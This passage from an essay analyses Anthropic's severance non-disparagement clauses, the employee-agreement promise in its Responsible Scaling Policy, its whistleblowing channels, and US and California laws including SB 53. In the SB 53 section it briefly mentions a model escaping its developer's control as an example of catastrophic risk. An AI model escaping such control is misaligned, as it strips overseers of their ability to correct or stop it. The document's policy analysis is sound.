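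That person need not have been one of the company's leaders. At Wave, a departing employee called Elizabeth got the clause removed from her agreement without dealing with either founder. She thought the person she negotiated with probably had the authority to change her agreement but not the default, so the founders might never have heard about it. Another Wave employee raised the clause, learned that he would have to take it up with someone else, and apparently ran out of time. Objections can easily get lost like this in a company that hasn't thought about its severance terms. Unlike Elizabeth, though, the employee at Anthropic did not get an exception, by Samin's account.

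## Written commitments and legal protections since July 2024

An employee who objects to a clause is in a stronger position if the company has publicly promised not to use it. In July 2024, Anthropic's former staff could point only to forum comments by McCandlish, who told signatories they could say they had signed. He also promised not to enforce the clauses against safety concerns. That October, the company added a related promise to its main safety policy. Some laws also limit what employers can ask departing employees to keep quiet about, though none of the main ones clearly protects someone who publicly argues that a lab is doing something legal but dangerous.

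### The promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and includes commitments about how the company governs itself. The original version, from September 2023, did not cover exit contracts. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, added two sentences under the heading "Employee agreements".

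Anthropic promises there not to bind employees, former employees or job candidates to non-disparagement terms that could "impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". McCandlish had called such criticism "feedback", which might have meant private complaints, but the word "publicly" removes that doubt. Whether a clause breaks the promise also depends on its effect, whatever the company intended. A clause written to protect managers' reputations would still break it if the clause made a former engineer afraid to publish an essay on the company's testing.

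Anthropic may still use non-disparagement clauses, but any it offers must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. For new agreements, this is better than McCandlish's promise not to enforce the old ones, because someone whose contract contains the exception can criticise Anthropic on safety without breaching it. The right to disclose covers only the clause's existence, so Anthropic can presumably keep the rest of the agreement confidential, including the sum it paid.

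Anthropic kept both sentences word for word in versions 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026) and 3.4 (effective 8 July 2026). Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, in which the company dropped a much more prominent commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The promise on employee agreements survived that rewrite, which is mild evidence that Anthropic means to keep it.

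### What the promise leaves open

Anthropic can still pay departing employees not to criticise its compensation, managers or business dealings. Neither the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) nor McCandlish's promise defines safety, so Mowshowitz's worry about an angry company deciding which criticism counts as safety-related still applies.

Anthropic leaves the interpretation of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out. A footnote in versions 2.0 and 2.2 added that the company would follow the judgment of this officer or the chief executive where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous. Either of them would be judging criticism of a company they help run. A court hearing a lawsuit over the contract would form its own view, but few former employees would want to settle the question in court. A clause with a vague safety exception arguably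 already breaks the promise, because a cautious person who cannot tell what the exception covers will hold back even criticism that it allows.

The list of people the promise covers does not include contractors or consultants. Nanda's agreement called him a "Consultant", so someone in his position today might not be covered.

The RSP also offers limited protection to people with older agreements, because it contains no release. Anthropic did write that it "will not impose" these obligations on former employees, and one could argue that holding someone to a clause she signed in 2023 counts as imposing it. However, former employees with such agreements are safer relying on McCandlish's narrower promises or asking for an individual release, as Nanda did. McCandlish also promised to honour Anthropic's side of mutual agreements, which suggests that the company regarded those contracts as still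 in force.

Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and can amend it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Under version 2.2 it had to publish changes before they took effect, but since version 3.0 it may publish them on the same day. As one defender of the 2026 rewrite argued, updating a policy is completely different from violating it, so Anthropic could withdraw the promise on non-disparagement without ever breaking it. Withdrawal would hurt people who had not yet left. Anyone with the exception in a signed contract would keep it, since a company cannot change a contract by editing a policy.

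Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping the promise. No severance agreement it has offered since October 2024 has become public, and no public evidence from 2026 shows what departing employees now sign. The company has filed a registration statement for a planned share offering, with more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Companies generally have to attach their executives' contracts to these filings, but not the severance template for ordinary staff, so the filing may not show whether Anthropic is keeping the promise.

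Public resignations are weak evidence too. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit over AI risk on 8 September 2026, and that the company's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day. Coxon evidently felt free to give his reasons, but companies mostly offer severance to people they dismiss, so Anthropic may never have asked him to sign anything when he resigned.

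### The internal reporting line

Staff can internally report suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including, since October 2024, breaches of the promise on employee agreements. An Anthropic employee described the reporting system in July 2024. An internal link led to a two-page policy and then to another company's website, where staff could write an anonymous report, attach documents and get a password for later messages. Anyone with the address could open the site, so people could use it from a private device or after leaving the company.

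Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish. Anyone who distrusted him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled these cases. A reader pointed out that this was little use to someone with a complaint about the chief executive, her brother. The employee replied that they would email another director in that situation, and offered to suggest adding the option. They also conceded that anonymity fails when only one person could have known the facts in a report, which leaves that person relying on the company's promise not to retaliate.

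Anthropic outlined this system in version 2.0 of the RSP but did not publish the detailed rules until December 2025, by which time it was under some pressure to do so. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which works on protections for insiders at AI companies, had launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) argued that outsiders cannot check whether a reporting channel is safe unless they can read its rules. It cited figures from the US securities regulator showing that the whistleblower had reported internally first in 75% of successful cases in 2021, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. An employer can usually punish only a whistleblower it knows about, so the second figure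 would be high even if most internal reports ended well, but it does suggest that people become exposed when they report internally.

AIWI counted Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The second claim is a little generous, because the dispute over the severance agreements had begun more than a year earlier and SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting process, was about to take effect. However, the law did not require companies to publish their policies, and four of the six companies AIWI tracked had still not published a full one.

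The December 2025 policy did not solve the problem the reader raised in 2024. Reports still went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, by then Jared Kaplan, another cofounder. Reports about Kaplan went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

AIWI called the policy partial because it covered only suspected breaches of the RSP. Other misconduct came under policies that Anthropic had not published, and AIWI asked how the policies fitted together. A researcher who suspects that the company misled a customer about a safety test might not know which policy applies. AIWI also asked on what legal basis Anthropic described internal reports about the RSP as protected from retaliation. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary policy is often legal. It was also unclear how far the policy covered outside research partners and other non-employees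 who work with Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) published a revised policy on 24 March 2026, with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Under the current RSP, staff must have a choice of recipients for their reports, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not the company substantiates them. Under version 2.0, the officer updated the board only on "substantial cases" and overall trends, which made it easier to keep a complaint from the board by finding it unsubstantiated.

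This is an improvement, although the RSP does not guarantee that reports go to someone independent of the chief executive. The public may also learn nothing from a successful report, because Anthropic must tell the board when it substantiates a material safety risk but only "may" tell anyone else.

### What the law protects

Three American rules most directly affect what a lab can put in an exit agreement. One is a 2023 decision about McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together. The other two are California laws: section 12964.5 of the Government Code, which sets a general rule on separation agreements, and SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI.

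| Rule | Who it covers | Whom they may tell | Public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McLaren Macomb* | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, managers or independent contractors | Anyone, including colleagues, unions and the press | Protected if it concerns working conditions |
| California Government Code, section 12964.5 | Employees who sign separation agreements under California law | Anyone | Protected if it discloses workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful |
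| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | Not protected |

McLaren Macomb, a hospital, had offered severance to 11 workers it was permanently furloughing. The agreements barred them from disclosing the terms and from making statements that could harm the hospital's image. The Board ruled that merely offering such an agreement was illegal because it discouraged workers from using their right to discuss and improve their conditions together. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital without deciding whether the Board's new general rule was correct. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had interpreted the decision broadly, which changed the guidance for the agency's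 prosecutors but did not overturn the decision. The Board had taken a more permissive view as recently as 2020, and its positions tend to shift with its membership, so a later majority could reverse the rule.

Even if applied in full, the decision offers little protection to employees who speak publicly about AI safety. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An engineer who tells the public that her lab's models are dangerous could lose protection for the same reason, unless she can connect the danger to the staff's own working conditions. Many senior researchers also manage other people, so they may not be covered at all.

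California's rule on separation agreements began with harassment cases but now protects a departing employee's right to discuss any workplace conduct that she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. A non-disparagement clause must state this exception. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines could have met this requirement, because seven days normally include five business days. The exception may not help someone worried about AI risk, because releasing a powerful model after too little testing may not break any law.

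SB 53 is the only one of these laws that deals with danger from AI. It took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic still listed it among its legal requirements in the July 2026 RSP. The law bars developers of the largest models from using a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from reporting that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. It also bars retaliation against covered employees who make such reports. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

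An engineer on a product team who finds evidence of such a danger is probably not a covered employee, since assessing it isn't her job. The definition also mentions employees but not former employees, so it is unclear how much the act helps people who have already left. Like the British exceptions in Nanda's agreement, the act protects reports to officials more strongly than reports to the public.

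The promise on employee agreements in Anthropic's RSP presumably remains voluntary. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but Anthropic handles the act's requirements in documents separate from the RSP.

### Pressures beyond the exit contract

Exit terms are only one influence on whether staff speak up. Current employees depend on the company for their salary, unvested equity and access to the work. Confidentiality rules also bind them, and usually still bind people who leave without a non-disparagement clause. SB 53 would probably not protect a covered employee who took concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR, because METR is a private organisation and not one of the recipients the act lists.

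Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), outside reviewers of its reports on model risks must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them. An Anthropic researcher who talks to those reviewers has less protection, because the promise on employee agreements is about non-disparagement and would not help her if the company accused her of mishandling confidential information.
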